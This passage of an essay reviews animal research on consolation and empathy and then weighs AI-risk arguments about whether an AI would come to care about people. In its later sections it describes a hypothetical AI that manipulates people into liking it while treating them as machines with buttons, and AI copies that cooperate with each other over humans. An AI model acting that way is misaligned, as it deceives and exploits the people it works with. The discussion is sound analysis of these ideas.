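Romero and de Waal found nearly the opposite pattern in captivity. The odds that a victim's friend would offer comfort were 2.7 times the odds for an aggressor's friend, which fits concern much better than peacemaking. The two teams may have measured different things, since Wittig and Boesch defined friends by food sharing and support in fights, while Romero and de Waal used grooming and sitting together. But 26 contacts are very little evidence to weigh against more than a thousand conflicts. Relationship repair probably explains some of what the Taï chimpanzees did, especially their visits to aggressors, but it is a poor general explanation of comfort for victims.

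The idea that bystanders comfort victims to avoid being attacked themselves has less support. Romero and de Waal found that the animals a victim often attacked were no more likely than others to comfort it. Victims attacked a bystander after fewer than 0.5% of fights, so bystanders were rarely in danger.

Studies disagree on whether consolation reduces stress. Chimpanzees scratch and groom themselves more when they are anxious, so researchers use both as signs of stress. National Geographic's *Chimps console each other to reduce stress after fights* reports that Orlaith Fraser, Daniel Stahl and Filippo Aureli watched about 30 chimpanzees at Chester Zoo and found that victims scratched and groomed themselves less after a bystander had consoled them. Koski and Sterck's *Triadic postconflict affiliation in captive chimpanzees* (2007) found no such effect in 643 pairs of observations. The chimpanzees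 in that study approached aggressors as often as victims, and also approached animals that showed no sign of stress.

Nobody has fully explained this disagreement, but settling it would not reveal the bystander's motive, because a bystander might calm another animal to benefit itself.

The largest chimpanzee study has results that fit both concern and exchange. According to Scientific American's *Simian Solicitude*, Teresa Romero and her colleagues analysed about 3,000 conflicts among roughly 30 chimpanzees over eight years. Bystanders offered comfort about 50% more often when the opponents had not made up, which suggests that they noticed who needed it. But they also favoured companions that had comforted them before, which is what we would expect if they were returning favours. A later paper, *Long-term consistency in chimpanzee consolation behaviour reflects empathetic personalities* (Webb,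 Romero and colleagues, 2017), found that some chimpanzees consistently comforted others more than their companions did. That looks more like temperament than a fresh calculation after each fight, though some chimpanzees may also have had more to gain from comforting others every time.

Friendly touch is also useful when nobody is hurt. *New study into humans' closest ape relatives suggests physical touch can promote social harmony* (2026) reports that chimpanzees and bonobos that embraced, touched and kissed more before a tense feeding session then spent more time eating side by side. An ape that hugs a victim may partly be trying to calm the whole group.

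### Bonobos with and without mothers

*Bonobos Respond to Distress in Others* (Clay and de Waal, 2013) compared 346 conflicts with calm periods at Lola ya Bonobo, a sanctuary in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. On average, bystanders made friendly contact with a victim sooner after the conflict than in the calm period, or only after the conflict, in 53.5% of comparisons. The reverse happened in 20.2%. Juveniles comforted victims more than adults did, so the behaviour probably doesn't require advanced reasoning about other minds. Bonobos raised by their mothers comforted victims more than orphans did, but all six mother-reared bystanders were juveniles, so the study couldn't fully separate the effect of upbringing from that of age.

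Kordon, Webb and colleagues (2024), in *Factors shaping socio-emotional trajectories in sanctuary-living bonobos*, followed up with observations from the same sanctuary over ten years. They analyzed comforting among 61 bonobos, 16 of them mother-reared, excluding contact between mothers and offspring and between siblings. Young mother-reared bonobos again comforted others more than orphans of the same age did. But they did so less as they grew up, eventually falling to the orphans' level, which stayed low throughout.

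A mother's care may well help young bonobos learn to respond to distress, as some writers think upbringing helps children to do. But most of the orphans had come from the illegal trade in pets and bushmeat, and many had also suffered injury, hunger or abuse. The mother-reared bonobos also attacked others more often than the orphans did, so they were not gentler in general.

Palagi and Norscia (2013), in *Bonobos Protect and Console Friends and Kin*, studied a colony at a Dutch zoo and compared comfort that bystanders offered unasked to victims of attacks with comfort that the victims sought. Victims' scratching returned to normal after uninvited comfort but stayed high after sought comfort. Palagi and Norscia suggest that victims may sense the goodwill in an uninvited gesture. It's also possible that the victims who sought comfort were more upset to begin with. Both kinds of contact also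 made further attacks on the victim less likely.

The bonobos in that study also offered comfort less often when the aggressor ranked high. Among pairs of bystanders and aggressors in which the bystander had offered comfort at least once, the bystander did so on about 30% of opportunities when the aggressor ranked low and 6% when it ranked high. If bonobos do feel concern for victims, fear of a powerful aggressor often seems to outweigh it.

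### Is the comforter calming itself?

Fights upset bystanders too, and physical contact is soothing, so a frightened chimpanzee might embrace the victim to calm itself. Observers can't easily rule this out after a real fight, but experimenters can upset one animal out of the others' sight, so that the event itself doesn't frighten them.

In 2016, James Burkett and colleagues tested whether prairie voles, small rodents that form lasting pairs, comfort distressed companions. They took one vole away, gave it mild electric shocks, and returned it to a companion that had not seen the shocks. The companion groomed the shocked vole much more than it groomed a partner that had only been away. Meadow voles, which are closely related but less social, did not do this. When the researchers blocked the action of oxytocin, a hormone involved in birth, nursing and pair bonds, in the prairie voles' anterior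 cingulate cortex, a brain region, the extra grooming stopped. This fits de Waal's idea that caring for companions grew out of caring for young.

The voles' grooming can't have been a leftover reaction to a fight. But the companions of a shocked vole became anxious too, and their stress hormones rose along with the shocked vole's. So they could have groomed it to make themselves feel better.

de Oliveira Terceiro, Willems and colleagues (2021), in *Monkey see, monkey feel?*, looked for comforters that weren't upset at all. They worked with 16 marmosets, small monkeys that raise their young cooperatively. While the rest of the group was outside, an experimenter either gave one marmoset a grape or showed it the grape and kept it. A teased marmoset raises the fur on its tail, and group members that came back to a marmoset in this state often raised theirs too. When the teased animal was upset,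 the first friendly interaction was more likely to come from a group member than from the animal itself. This was true even of group members whose own tails stayed smooth, so de Oliveira Terceiro and colleagues conclude that these animals weren't trying to soothe themselves.

That conclusion is plausible but weakly supported. The result is based on each side's share of the first friendly approaches, so if an upset marmoset approached others less, the others' share would rise even if they tried no harder to comfort it. Raised tails had mostly gone down after three minutes, and friendly contact rarely began before then, so much of the comfort reached marmosets that had already calmed down.

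A strong bond doesn't always lead to comfort either. *Wild jackdaws respond to their partner's distress, but not with consolation* is a 2021 study of these small crows whose title states its finding. The paper also warns that most studies of consolation leave room for other explanations.

### Rats that open doors

Comforting a companion takes little effort, and a hug may be pleasant for both animals. In 2011 Inbal Ben-Ami Bartal, Jean Decety and Peggy Mason tested whether rats would do something more deliberate. They locked a rat in a narrow plastic tube and let its cage-mate roam outside for an hour a day. The free rat could open the tube by pushing its door, but nobody trained it to. Within twelve days, 23 of 30 rats had learned to open the tube, compared with 5 of 40 in control conditions such as an empty tube. When a second tube held chocolate chips, the rats opened both and usually left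 some chocolate for the other rat.

A lonely rat might open the door just for company. Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues had tried to rule this out by releasing the trapped rat into a separate compartment, and the free rats kept opening the door. In 2014 Alan Silberberg and colleagues replied that rats who had already learned that the door led to company might keep opening it out of habit. In their own experiment, rats that had no contact with the trapped rat from the start were slow to free it, and they opened the door more readily once doing so brought the two together.

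Later experiments make a desire for company a less convincing explanation. In 2015 Nobuya Sato and colleagues put a rat in a pool of water that it could leave only if its cage-mate opened a door. The cage-mates soon learned to do this, but they didn't open the door for a dry rat, which would have provided the same company. Given a choice between freeing a wet rat and opening another door to get food, they usually freed the rat first. In 2020 Stewart Cox and Carmela Reichel found that rats would pull a chain to get a cage-mate out of water even when the two stayed apart afterwards.

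Rats therefore seem to respond to another rat's distress, and not only to the prospect of company. But they may help in order to relieve their own distress. Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues reported in 2016 that rats on an anti-anxiety drug stopped freeing trapped companions but still opened a tube to get chocolate. This shows that the rats' help depends on emotion, as the nurse's does when the old man's fear moves her. People on the same drug might also be slower to help, but we wouldn't conclude that their kindness had always been selfish.

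### Chimpanzees and costless giving

If chimpanzees care about their companions, they should be willing to feed them when they can do so without giving up any food themselves. In 2005 Joan Silk and colleagues offered 18 chimpanzees two options. Both gave the chooser the same food, but one also fed a chimpanzee in the enclosure opposite. The choosers had lived with these partners for years, but they picked the generous option no more often when a partner was there than when the enclosure was empty.

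Several later experiments also found indifference, but others found that chimpanzees helped. In 2007 Felix Warneken and colleagues reported that chimpanzees would hand a stick to a person reaching for it and unfasten a door so that another chimpanzee could get to food. In 2011 Victoria Horner and colleagues, including de Waal, had seven female chimpanzees choose between tokens of two colours. One colour fed only the chooser, and the other fed a partner as well. All seven preferred the token that fed both. They chose it more often when the partner waited calmly or mildly drew attention to itself than when it begged or spat at them, so harassment can't explain their generosity.

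Chimpanzees may also help by accident, because they enjoy operating the equipment. Claudio Tennie, Keith Jensen and Josep Call tested this in 2016. For some chimpanzees, releasing a box let a partner get food, and for others, releasing it took the food out of the partner's reach. Both groups released the box about equally often. That is hard to explain if chimpanzees reliably want their companions to eat, and it casts doubt on earlier experiments that lacked such a control. It matters less for Horner's experiment, in which the chimpanzees had to choose a token either way.

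The failures don't undermine the evidence from consolation, because a chimpanzee without a banana is not in distress. But they suggest that chimpanzees' concern, if they have it, is mostly a response to visible trouble. No experiment has clearly found a chimpanzee doing what the nurse does when checking on the old man while he sleeps.

### Friends, relatives and strangers

The animals that help most reliably favor relatives and companions. Among pairs in the Dutch bonobo colony in which the bystander had comforted the victim at least once, relatives offered comfort at about 63% of opportunities, unrelated friends at 25% and other group members at 12%. Romero's chimpanzees comforted relatives and close companions two to three times as often as others. The prairie voles in Burkett's experiment did not give shocked strangers extra grooming.

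This favouritism fits de Waal's point that empathy is stronger towards those who are close. But friends are also the companions most likely to return a favour, so the same pattern fits a selfish motive. Helping strangers would be better evidence of caring, and rats sometimes do it. In 2014 Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues found that rats would free strangers of their own strain from the tube, even when they met a different one each day and so were unlikely to have the favour returned. They mostly left strangers of an unfamiliar strain inside.

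After sharing a cage for two weeks with one rat of the other strain, the rats began to free strangers of that strain as well. Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues also had mothers of one strain raise newborn pups of another. When these pups grew up, they freed strangers of their foster mother's strain but not of their own, so their preference came from the rats they had lived with and not from their genes.

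Jingzhi Tan and Brian Hare reported in 2013 that bonobos with a pile of food would open a door to let a stranger share it, and preferred the stranger to a member of their own group. They also helped a stranger get food when the two could not meet. But they would not give up food they already had unless they could meet the stranger, so they probably shared partly to make a new acquaintance.

The fostered rats are the more encouraging case for anyone who hopes that AI systems will care about people. If familiarity can matter more than kinship, an AI could care about people without being related to them. But the same rats ignored trapped members of their own strain because they had never lived with any, so an AI that developed mainly among other AIs might ignore people for the same reason.

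## Did empathy evolve many times or once?

Chimpanzees, voles and rats seem to respond to a companion's distress, but they are all mammals and may have inherited this tendency from one early ancestor. The strength of the argument from social animals depends heavily on how many times the tendency evolved separately.

Suppose one theory gives each social lineage a 90% chance of evolving caring, and a rival theory gives it 10%. A single origin multiplies the odds in favor of the first theory by nine. Ten independent origins multiply them by 9¹⁰, or about 3.5 billion. Ten species that inherited caring from one ancestor count as one origin, so together they multiply the odds only by nine. Each social lineage that never evolved caring divides the odds by nine, so a fair count has to include those lineages too.

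Biologists estimate the number of origins from a family tree. This one gives rough dates for the last common ancestor of each group:

```
All the animals below (over 500 million years ago)
├── octopuses and ants
└── vertebrates (about 450 million years ago)
    ├── zebrafish
    └── birds and mammals (about 320 million years ago)
        ├── ravens and parrots
        └── rats, dogs and chimpanzees
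```

If only rats, dogs and chimpanzees comforted companions, the simplest explanation would be that the behavior evolved once, in an early mammal. If ravens do it too, then either birds evolved it separately or the behavior is much older and many lineages have lost it.

### An old alarm system

The evidence for a shared origin is strongest for emotional contagion, in which one animal catches another's fear or distress. Oxytocin, a hormone involved in nursing and in comforting among voles, is much older than mammals. *Oxytocin Receptors Regulate Social Preference in Zebrafish* notes that every vertebrate investigated so far has some version of the hormone.

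An injured zebrafish releases a substance from its skin that makes other zebrafish dart about and then freeze. Seeing frightened fish can have the same effect. Akinrinade, Kareklas and colleagues (2023), in *Evolutionarily conserved role of oxytocin in social fear contagion in zebrafish*, tested whether this spread of fear by sight depends on oxytocin. They let a fish watch a shoal in a neighbouring tank and put the alarm substance in the shoal's water, where the observer couldn't smell it. Ordinary observers froze more when the shoal was frightened. Mutants that lacked oxytocin or either of its two receptors did not. Injecting oxytocin restored the reaction in fish that couldn't make their own. The brain areas involved correspond to areas that rodents use when they catch fear from each other.

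Hans Hofmann, a neuroscientist who did not take part in the study, says in the Associated Press report *Feel your pain?* (2023) that this processing may have existed 450 million years ago. If so, mammals and fish inherited a way of catching fear from others, which is very different from caring about them. A fish that freezes when its neighbours freeze is less likely to be eaten, so it benefits even if it is indifferent to them.

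A second experiment tested something closer to concern. Each observer watched two videos of the same fish, one of it in distress and one of it swimming normally. Both screens then showed it swimming normally. Ordinary fish preferred to be near the screen where it had been distressed, while the mutants preferred the other one. Akinrinade and colleagues suggest that approaching a distressed fish might help it, but they say this needs further evidence. The observers might also have approached to find out what the danger was.

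Oxytocin doesn't reliably make animals kinder either. Hofmann compares it to a thermostat that determines what is socially important at a given moment, so it may lead an animal to court or to flee. *Social isolation modulates appetite and avoidance behavior via a common oxytocinergic circuit* cites a finding that disabling an oxytocin receptor enhanced social development in zebrafish. Two lineages that share a hormone can also independently evolve the same new use for it, so a shared hormone doesn't prove that they inherited the behaviour from a common ancestor.

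### Ravens and parrots

Birds are the best candidates for a separate origin of empathy. Fraser and Bugnyar (2010), in *Do Ravens Show Consolation?*, observed 13 hand-reared ravens in Austria and compared the aftermath of 152 conflicts with calm periods. Victims got more friendly contact from bystanders than usual. On average, it came sooner after the conflict than in the calm period in 38% of comparisons, and later in 15%. Bystanders were more likely to comfort the victim after a violent fight. They had closer relationships with the victim than with the aggressor, so they probably weren't making peace on the aggressor's behalf. Comforting also carried some risk, since another raven attacked the comforter afterwards in 6 of 64 cases.

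Fraser and Bugnyar did not record the ravens' calls, so some victims may have called for comfort. They also could not tell whether the comforters were calming themselves. After they accounted for how often each pair normally made contact, only relatives stood out as comforters.

*Wild jackdaws respond to their partner's distress, but not with consolation* reports that males did not comfort their distressed mates. Jackdaws belong to the same family as ravens and pair for life, which ought to make comfort between mates even more likely. The researchers played the sound of a strange male landing on the nest box while a female was incubating and her mate was away. Strange males sometimes force themselves on females at the nest, and the researchers also had film of six such attacks. When the mates returned, they tended to touch the females less than before and visit less often. Comfort among captive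 ravens may therefore be a poor guide to how the crow family behaves in the wild, where a male that stays to comfort his mate has less time to find food or watch for intruders.

Désirée Brucks and Auguste von Bayern taught African grey parrots to exchange metal tokens for food. They then gave ten tokens to a parrot that couldn't reach the experimenter and none to a neighbour that could. According to the Max Planck Society's *Prosocial and tolerant parrots help others to obtain food* (2020), the first parrot passed its tokens to the neighbour, but not when the neighbour couldn't exchange them either. It got no food for helping and didn't know that the roles would later be reversed.

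When the roles were reversed, however, parrots gave more tokens to partners that had given them more, according to The Conversation's *African grey parrots help each other in times of need*. In another experiment, parrots could choose a token that fed only themselves or one that also fed a neighbour. They chose at random until they began taking turns with the neighbour, and then quickly learned to choose the token that fed both. That looks more like exchange than care. *Polly share a cracker* (Vyawahare, 2020) reports that Brucks wanted to find out whether empathy was involved or the parrots were only responding to signals.

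### How independent is a second origin?

Ravens and mammals last shared an ancestor 320 million years ago. If ravens console one another and that ancestor did not, then consolation evolved separately in ravens and mammals, an example of convergent evolution. It might still depend on traits that both inherited from that ancestor. Both have nerve cells that communicate with many of the same chemicals, and both have a version of oxytocin. Both also feed and protect their young, although birds and mammals probably evolved most of this care separately.

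*Convergent evolution as natural experiment* (Powell and Mariscal, 2015) explains why a trait that evolved many times on Earth may still be unlikely to evolve elsewhere. Insects and spiders have evolved to look like ants more than 70 times, but only because there were ants to imitate. If ants are an accident of history, even 70 origins don't make ant mimics likely on another planet. Similarly, related lineages may keep evolving the same trait because they inherited machinery that makes it easy to evolve. Powell and Mariscal call this "Gouldian repetition", after the biologist Stephen Jay Gould, who argued that life would turn out very differently if its history ran again.

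Powell and Mariscal reserve "true convergence" for traits that evolve repeatedly for reasons other than shared inherited machinery. Dolphins and ichthyosaurs, extinct marine reptiles, both evolved streamlined bodies, and water would favour that shape in almost any fast swimmer. A few such cases are better evidence than dozens of ant mimics. Distance on the family tree is a useful sign of independence, but they warn that very distant relatives can still use the same inherited machinery. So even a well-established case of consolation in ravens would count as less than a fully independent second origin.

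A 2026 review finds that birds and mammals have converged in many social abilities. Newen, Griem and colleagues (2026), in *Animal empathy reconsidered*, rate groups of animals on 24 abilities, giving 0 for an absent ability, 2 for a weak one and 4 for a strong one. Averaging their ratings within each of five dimensions gives these profiles:

| | Rats and mice | Dogs and wolves | Crow family | Great apes |
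|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing another's feelings | 2.0 | 3.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| Understanding another's situation | 1.2 | 2.8 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Taking another's perspective | 0.4 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Flexible behaviour | 3.2 | 3.2 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Social coordination | 2.4 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 4.0 |

Newen and colleagues emphasise how similar dogs and crows are, and attribute this to convergent evolution in social animals. By these averages, crows are even more similar to apes than to dogs. But each column combines the best results from several species, so jackdaws' failure to console doesn't lower the crow family's score.

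The profiles are also poor evidence about caring. Newen and colleagues count an attitude of care as part of full empathy in humans, but for animals they replaced it with flexible behaviour and social coordination, because they thought care was mostly inaccessible without language. The con artist who telephones the old man would score well on most of these abilities. The table is therefore better evidence that social life produces clever, socially skilled animals than that it produces caring ones.

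### Octopuses, ants and killers

Octopuses can solve puzzles and open jars, but most live alone, and nobody has shown that they comfort one another. They are a good counterexample to the idea that intelligence alone leads to caring. But they can't show that social life is what produces caring, because they also lack long parental care. A mother usually guards her eggs and dies around the time they hatch.

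Ants are intensely social, and in some species they rescue one another. *O Sister, Where Art Thou?* (Miler and Turza, 2021) describes experiments in which researchers tied an ant to a piece of paper with nylon thread and partly buried it in sand. Ants from its colony dug away the sand, pulled at its legs and bit through the thread, but they ignored thread that wasn't holding a nestmate. They didn't help adults from other colonies. They also ignored nestmates that researchers had chilled until unconscious, which suggests that a chemical signal from the victim triggers the rescue.

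Other ants treat the wounded. In one species, 80% of untreated injured ants died within a day, compared with 10% of those whose nestmates licked their wounds, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Can altruism exist without empathy?*. Newen and colleagues don't count this help as empathy, because they consider it rigid and unrelated to the victim's feelings. Many people would probably take the same behavior in apes as proof of compassion.

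Kin selection explains well why ants rescue nestmates, because workers are usually sisters. Karen Hollis, who studies ant rescue, gives this explanation in The Christian Science Monitor's *First-responder ants suggest helping may be widespread in nature*. Ants make less effort to rescue nestmates whose lives researchers have shortened with carbon dioxide, whereas a nurse might give a dying patient more attention. Perhaps the short-lived ants signal less strongly or are worth less to the colony.

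But even kinship and danger together don't guarantee rescue. *Formica fusca* lives in the same sandy places as two related species and faces the same predators, antlion larvae that trap ants in pits. Researchers saw the other two species rescue nestmates from antlions, but never saw *Formica fusca* do so.

Social life can also make animals more violent. In a 2014 comparison of mammals, Dieter Lukas and Elise Huchard found that males evolved to kill infants mainly in social species where a few males father most of the young. A male lion that takes over a pride often kills the pride's cubs, which makes their mothers ready to mate again sooner. The same year, Michael Wilson and colleagues reported 152 observed, inferred or suspected killings by chimpanzees, from five decades of research on 18 communities. About two-thirds were attacks on other communities, and the attackers typically outnumbered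 their victims by about eight to one.

Chimpanzees are among the animals most likely to care about one another, and they can comfort a companion. But they can also kill a neighbour when they have the numbers to do it safely, which is especially awkward for the social argument.

### Social life, kinship and parental care

The animals in this comparison differ in more than how social they are:

| | Lives in groups | Care of the young | Response to another in trouble |
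|---|---|---|---|
| Octopuses | Mostly no | Eggs only | None known |
| Zebrafish | Yes | None | Catch its fear and may approach |
| Ants | Yes, mostly with sisters | By older sisters | Rescue in some species |
| Ravens | Yes, especially before breeding | By both parents | Comfort in captivity |
| Japanese macaques | Yes | Long, by the mother | No comfort found |
| Chimpanzees | Yes | Long, by the mother | Comfort, but more in some groups than others |

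Social animals seem likely to notice one another's alarm, and close kin are likely to help one another, though possibly without feeling anything. Comforting appears mainly in social animals that also care for their young, as de Waal's account would predict. But parental care and social life together are not enough. De Oliveira Terceiro and colleagues note that researchers have reported consolation in Tonkean macaques but not in Japanese macaques, baboons or lemurs. Fraser and Bugnyar cite a study in which Japanese macaque mothers did not comfort even their own young after an attack.

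Animals that care for their young for years but live mostly alone, such as orangutans and bears, would help to separate the influence of parental care from that of social life. If they respond to others' distress as readily as chimpanzees do, parental care probably matters more. Researchers seldom include them in studies of consolation, which usually look at what animals do after a fight in their group.

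Which influence is stronger matters a great deal for AI. If parental care matters more, a machine shaped only by social life might become a skilled cooperator without ever caring about anyone. The same might be true of an intelligent species descended from ants, which would resemble the insect-like aliens that Yudkowsky and Soares imagine.

### One planet

Even the octopus is not a fully independent case. Its ancestors separated from ours more than 500 million years ago, but we both inherited nerve cells and signalling chemicals from a common ancestor. In 2018 Eric Edsinger and Gül Dölen gave a few octopuses MDMA, a drug that makes people more sociable, and the octopuses spent more time near another octopus.

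We have only one history of life to examine, which Powell and Mariscal call the "n = 1" problem. Traits that evolved more than once within that history can partly make up for this, but only when their separate origins don't depend on the same inherited mechanisms. No known case of comforting or helping clearly meets that condition. The animal evidence therefore gives us some reason to expect a mind with a completely different origin to be socially skilled if it has to deal with others, but very little reason to expect it to care about them.

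Caring might still resemble a streamlined body more than it resembles ant mimicry. The envelope game suggests why, since a partner who doesn't calculate may be more trustworthy whatever she is made of. Streamlining also helps submarines, so it is useful outside biology. To test whether caring is too, researchers would have to study minds that did not evolve on Earth, and the only ones available are machines.

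## Why did AI risk writers think the pattern would not carry over?

Long before there were capable AIs to study, some writers on AI risk argued that an AI could get what it wanted from people without caring about them, because its mind would work differently from an animal's. They thought this could be true even of an AI that needed people, dealt with them every day and was no more powerful than they were.

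### Predicting people without feeling for them

Yudkowsky's *Sympathetic Minds* (2009) starts from how people understand one another. A brain is too complicated for anyone to work out from scratch, but you have a similar one. To guess how a friend will take bad news, you can put yourself in something like her state and see how you react. Yudkowsky linked this to mirror neurons, cells that fire both when a monkey does something and when it watches another do the same.

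He called this kind of prediction empathy, and used "sympathy" for smiling when someone else smiles and hurting when they hurt. A mother who winces whenever her baby does will help with hunger, cold and splinters without needing a separate instinct for each. Her brain already had machinery for copying another's state, so it was "a short step" to feeling that state as her own. Evolution could in principle have given her an abstract wish for her relatives to get what they want, but her brain would then have needed to define wanting. Sympathy also helped people keep allies, since someone who winces when his friends wince will avoid many different things that would anger them.

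An AI could skip all this by running a separate model of a person that doesn't involve its own goals. Yudkowsky imagined an AI that wants only paperclips but is still too weak to do without people. It would learn which actions make people like it, and it might display a smile, but it would see people as "just machines with pressable buttons". He suggested imagining its view of us by picturing yourself as a woodsaw with levers, some of which produce coins while others might fire a bullet.

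He did not extend this to every mind. He thought a significant fraction of intelligent aliens might have sympathy, because mirror neurons evolved once and could evolve again. He thus conceded much of the claim that social life can produce caring in animals, but nothing about machines, which didn't evolve.

The essay's AI is also rather unlike today's. It picks whichever action it expects to produce the most paperclips. Yudkowsky contrasted this with reinforcement learning, in which rewards strengthen the behaviour that led to them, and he thought only minds that learn this way could have happiness. AI companies now use reinforcement learning to train their models. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares acknowledged this in *Curiosity Isn't Convergent* (2025), but doubted that the training produces anything like the human system of pleasure and pain.

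### Soares's four claims

Soares (2022), in *Niceness is unnatural*, begins by stating the opposing view generously. Perhaps a young mind surrounded by other agents, which rewards teach to get on with them and penalties teach not to cross them, has only a few ways to succeed. One common way might be to make kindness one of its core goals. As evidence he mentions, on his opponents' behalf, that sociopaths haven't taken over the human population. People can often spot someone who wants a deal but doesn't care about them, and such people do worse. Soares pieced this view together partly from writers on how people form values, and rejected it for four reasons:

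1. **Other devices can do the same work.** Kind ancestors had more children, presumably because they formed alliances more easily. An agent could also win allies by having a record of honesty, by making its thinking easy to read, or by merging with them completely.
2. **Human kindness is full of detail.** It includes settings for how far to adopt another's goals, how long to stay patient and which kinds of cheating to notice. Power corrupts people, and a slightly different kind of power might corrupt an AI in a way nobody had thought to guard against.
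3. **Empathy depends on shared architecture.** People seem to model others with the same machinery they use to model themselves, so imagining someone's pain easily becomes painful. An AI might represent itself and us in quite different formats.
4. **Reflection may strip kindness out.** An AI might notice that it is kind only when a smiling person is in front of its camera. A person might resolve that inconsistency by being kind to everyone, but the AI might resolve it by giving up kindness.

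Soares admits that each of his examples of reflection is implausible on its own. He uses them to argue that small differences in how a mind resolves its conflicts can lead to very different behaviour.

One commenter thought "Niceness is contingent" would have been a better title, since niceness occurs often and reliably in nature. But even Soares's critics mostly shared his doubt that social life would make AIs kind by itself. Two of the longest replies came from Steven Byrnes, who studies how innate drives give rise to human social instincts, and a reviewer of posts on value formation. Both thought that rerunning something like evolution among AIs was a bad way to get kind ones. They hoped instead that engineers would find out how kindness works in people and then produce it deliberately.

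### Stubbed toes and robot arms

In *Human Values Are Contingent*, a page in the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares ask why you wince when someone else drops a rock on their toe. They guess that our ancestors predicted one another by pretending to be one another, and that evolution never fully separated the pretence from their own feelings. Gradient descent can't use this shortcut in the same way, because a new network doesn't start with a humanlike brain. It also has no toes, so it can't learn that a stubbed toe hurts by imagining stubbing its own.

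Yudkowsky and Soares also imagine aliens that were good at mathematics before they began living in large groups. Evolution might have given these aliens exact instincts about kinship, so that they felt differently about an individual who shared 50% of their ancestry than about one who shared 12.5%. The aliens might then ally only with relatives or by explicit agreement, and never develop a general fondness for companions. Yudkowsky and Soares would be sad but not shocked to learn that only, say, 1% of alien species cared about other species. They think such care is much less likely to appear by itself in an AI that learned by solving artificial problems and predicting human text.

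Yudkowsky and Soares think an AI can do without kindness, just as a robot arm can do without soft skin and a supply of blood. Someone who had seen only living arms might expect a robot arm to need both. They add that a submarine moves through water without swimming.

The robot arm and the aliens illustrate that a machine needn't solve a problem the way an animal does, but they can't show which animal traits a machine will lack. A submarine doesn't swim, but it is streamlined for the same reason a dolphin is. The mathematical aliens are hypothetical, and ants, the most similar animals on Earth, are bad at arithmetic. The stubbed toe example goes beyond illustration to argue that the similarity between human brains is a cause of human empathy, and that AI lacks this similarity. Evidence about how brains and neural networks represent people could prove that wrong.

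### Can something else do the work of kindness?

Soares's substitutes look weaker if you ask how far a partner could rely on them. A record of honesty shows that an agent has behaved well so far, but the helper in the envelope game who was waiting for a temptation worth 20 points had behaved well too. It is more useful for an agent to make its thinking easy to read, but this only shows partners the motives it already has, and they will leave if they can see that it would betray them for 20 points. An agent that others can read therefore gains from having trustworthy motives, which might include caring. Merging would make AIs loyal to one another but leave out anyone who couldn't merge.

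Commitment theory weakens Soares's claim to that extent, though rigid promise-keeping could still take the place of caring.

*Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, another page of the supplement, makes a better argument for the same claim. Natural selection had to fit the instructions for building a person into about 750 megabytes of DNA, which left no room for a complete guide to lying. Our ancestors also had to seem honest before they were clever enough to work out when a lie was safe. Genes that made them actually care about their friends were a simple way to make them look like good friends.

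Gradient descent isn't limited in this way, because it adjusts every parameter directly. Llama 3.1 405B, a 2024 language model, has 405 billion parameters. At two bytes each, they take up 810 gigabytes, about a thousand times as much as the human genome. A network that large can learn how a friend would talk in a vast number of situations without being a friend.

This may well explain why evolution produced real friendship and why training might not. But a network with room for a more calculating solution won't necessarily learn it, and Yudkowsky and Soares accept that gradient descent also favours simple solutions to some extent. Extra capacity also doesn't seem to remove caring that is already there. People learn far more than their genes could specify, and most adults know many situations in which they could safely cheat a friend, yet they still care about their friends.

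*Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent*, a reply to the book, objects to comparing training with natural selection because AI developers, like breeders, know what they want. People who wanted gentle dogs could breed from the gentlest ones, whereas nobody bred our ancestors for kindness. This is a good reason to be more hopeful about deliberate training than about social life alone. But breeders can select only for what they can observe, and a language model has many more ways than a puppy to appear gentle without being so.

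A commenter on *The curious case of pretty good human inner/outer alignment*, following the philosopher Brian Skyrms, argues that humans are nice because genes spread from place to place, so cooperative individuals mostly meet others like themselves. This explanation doesn't mention empathy. A powerful AI would have little reason to think its choices are correlated with ours, but copies of the same AI would have excellent reason to think this about each other. If the explanation is right, AIs may cooperate much more readily with their copies than with us.

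### How much of the detail matters?

Soares's list of details is worrying only if small differences in them have large effects. One commenter on his post said the whole case depended on this, and asked what the evidence for it was. Suppose kindness has ten independent settings, and an AI's kindness is good for people only if all ten are close enough to ours. The chance that all ten are close enough is about 35% if each has a 90% chance, and about 90% if each has a 99% chance. Nobody knows how many such settings there are or how close they have to be, and Soares doesn't try to estimate either.

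Some details of human kindness matter more than others. We would hardly mind an AI twice as patient as a human friend, but we would mind very much if it cared only about other AIs. The reviewer who replied to Soares was also less worried about copying everyday human niceness than about getting an AI to care about others at all. The reviewer argued that engineers wouldn't need to copy DNA or slow neurons, since the history of human kindness matters only through the minds it produced.

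Another commenter argued that human altruism can't depend on the details of human values, because people care about animals too. On this view, an AI might try to keep as many options open to people as possible, whatever they wanted to do. Someone objected that the easiest way to give people more options might be to change them drastically, perhaps even changing what they want. The reply was that it would be easier for a powerful AI to make itself smarter and use its abilities on people's behalf. The goal of keeping people's options open needs fewer details than Soares's list suggests, but the objection shows how easily someone could leave out an important one.

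### Does learning from text change the argument?

Kaj Sotala's *The preference fulfillment hypothesis* (2023) responds directly to Soares. People constantly simulate what others want, even in a grocery store, and often enjoy helping strangers they will never meet again. Sotala suggests that caring consists of this simulation plus a small extra component that makes us value what we predict others would like. AI developers have to create most of this anyway, because an AI that follows instructions well has to predict what people want, so making it kind might take only a little extra work.

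Byrnes replied that the extra component is the hard part, because an advanced AI will understand what people mean by "not killing everyone", but someone still has to make it want that. He thought that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, probably already represented people's preferences much better than toddlers do. If so, being unusually good at predicting others isn't what makes toddlers care about them. Sotala answered that language had also turned out to be easier for networks to learn than almost anyone expected, and that caring might need only small changes to the reward function, though he couldn't say which ones.

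In *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models* (2023), Beren Millidge argued that empathy arises naturally from the way brains learn what is good or bad for them. What they learn about one situation spreads to similar ones, so a friend's burnt hand might upset you because it resembles your own. Byrnes replied in *Against empathy-by-default* that the two situations aren't very similar, and that brains easily learn different feelings about things that have something in common, such as tofu and feta.

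Experience should also teach a mind to stop confusing what happens to others with what happens to itself. If you expected to taste chocolate whenever you watched a friend eat it, you would be wrong every time, and the expectation would fade. Once a mind can tell itself apart from others, something has to keep its empathy going, and in people evolution may have provided it.

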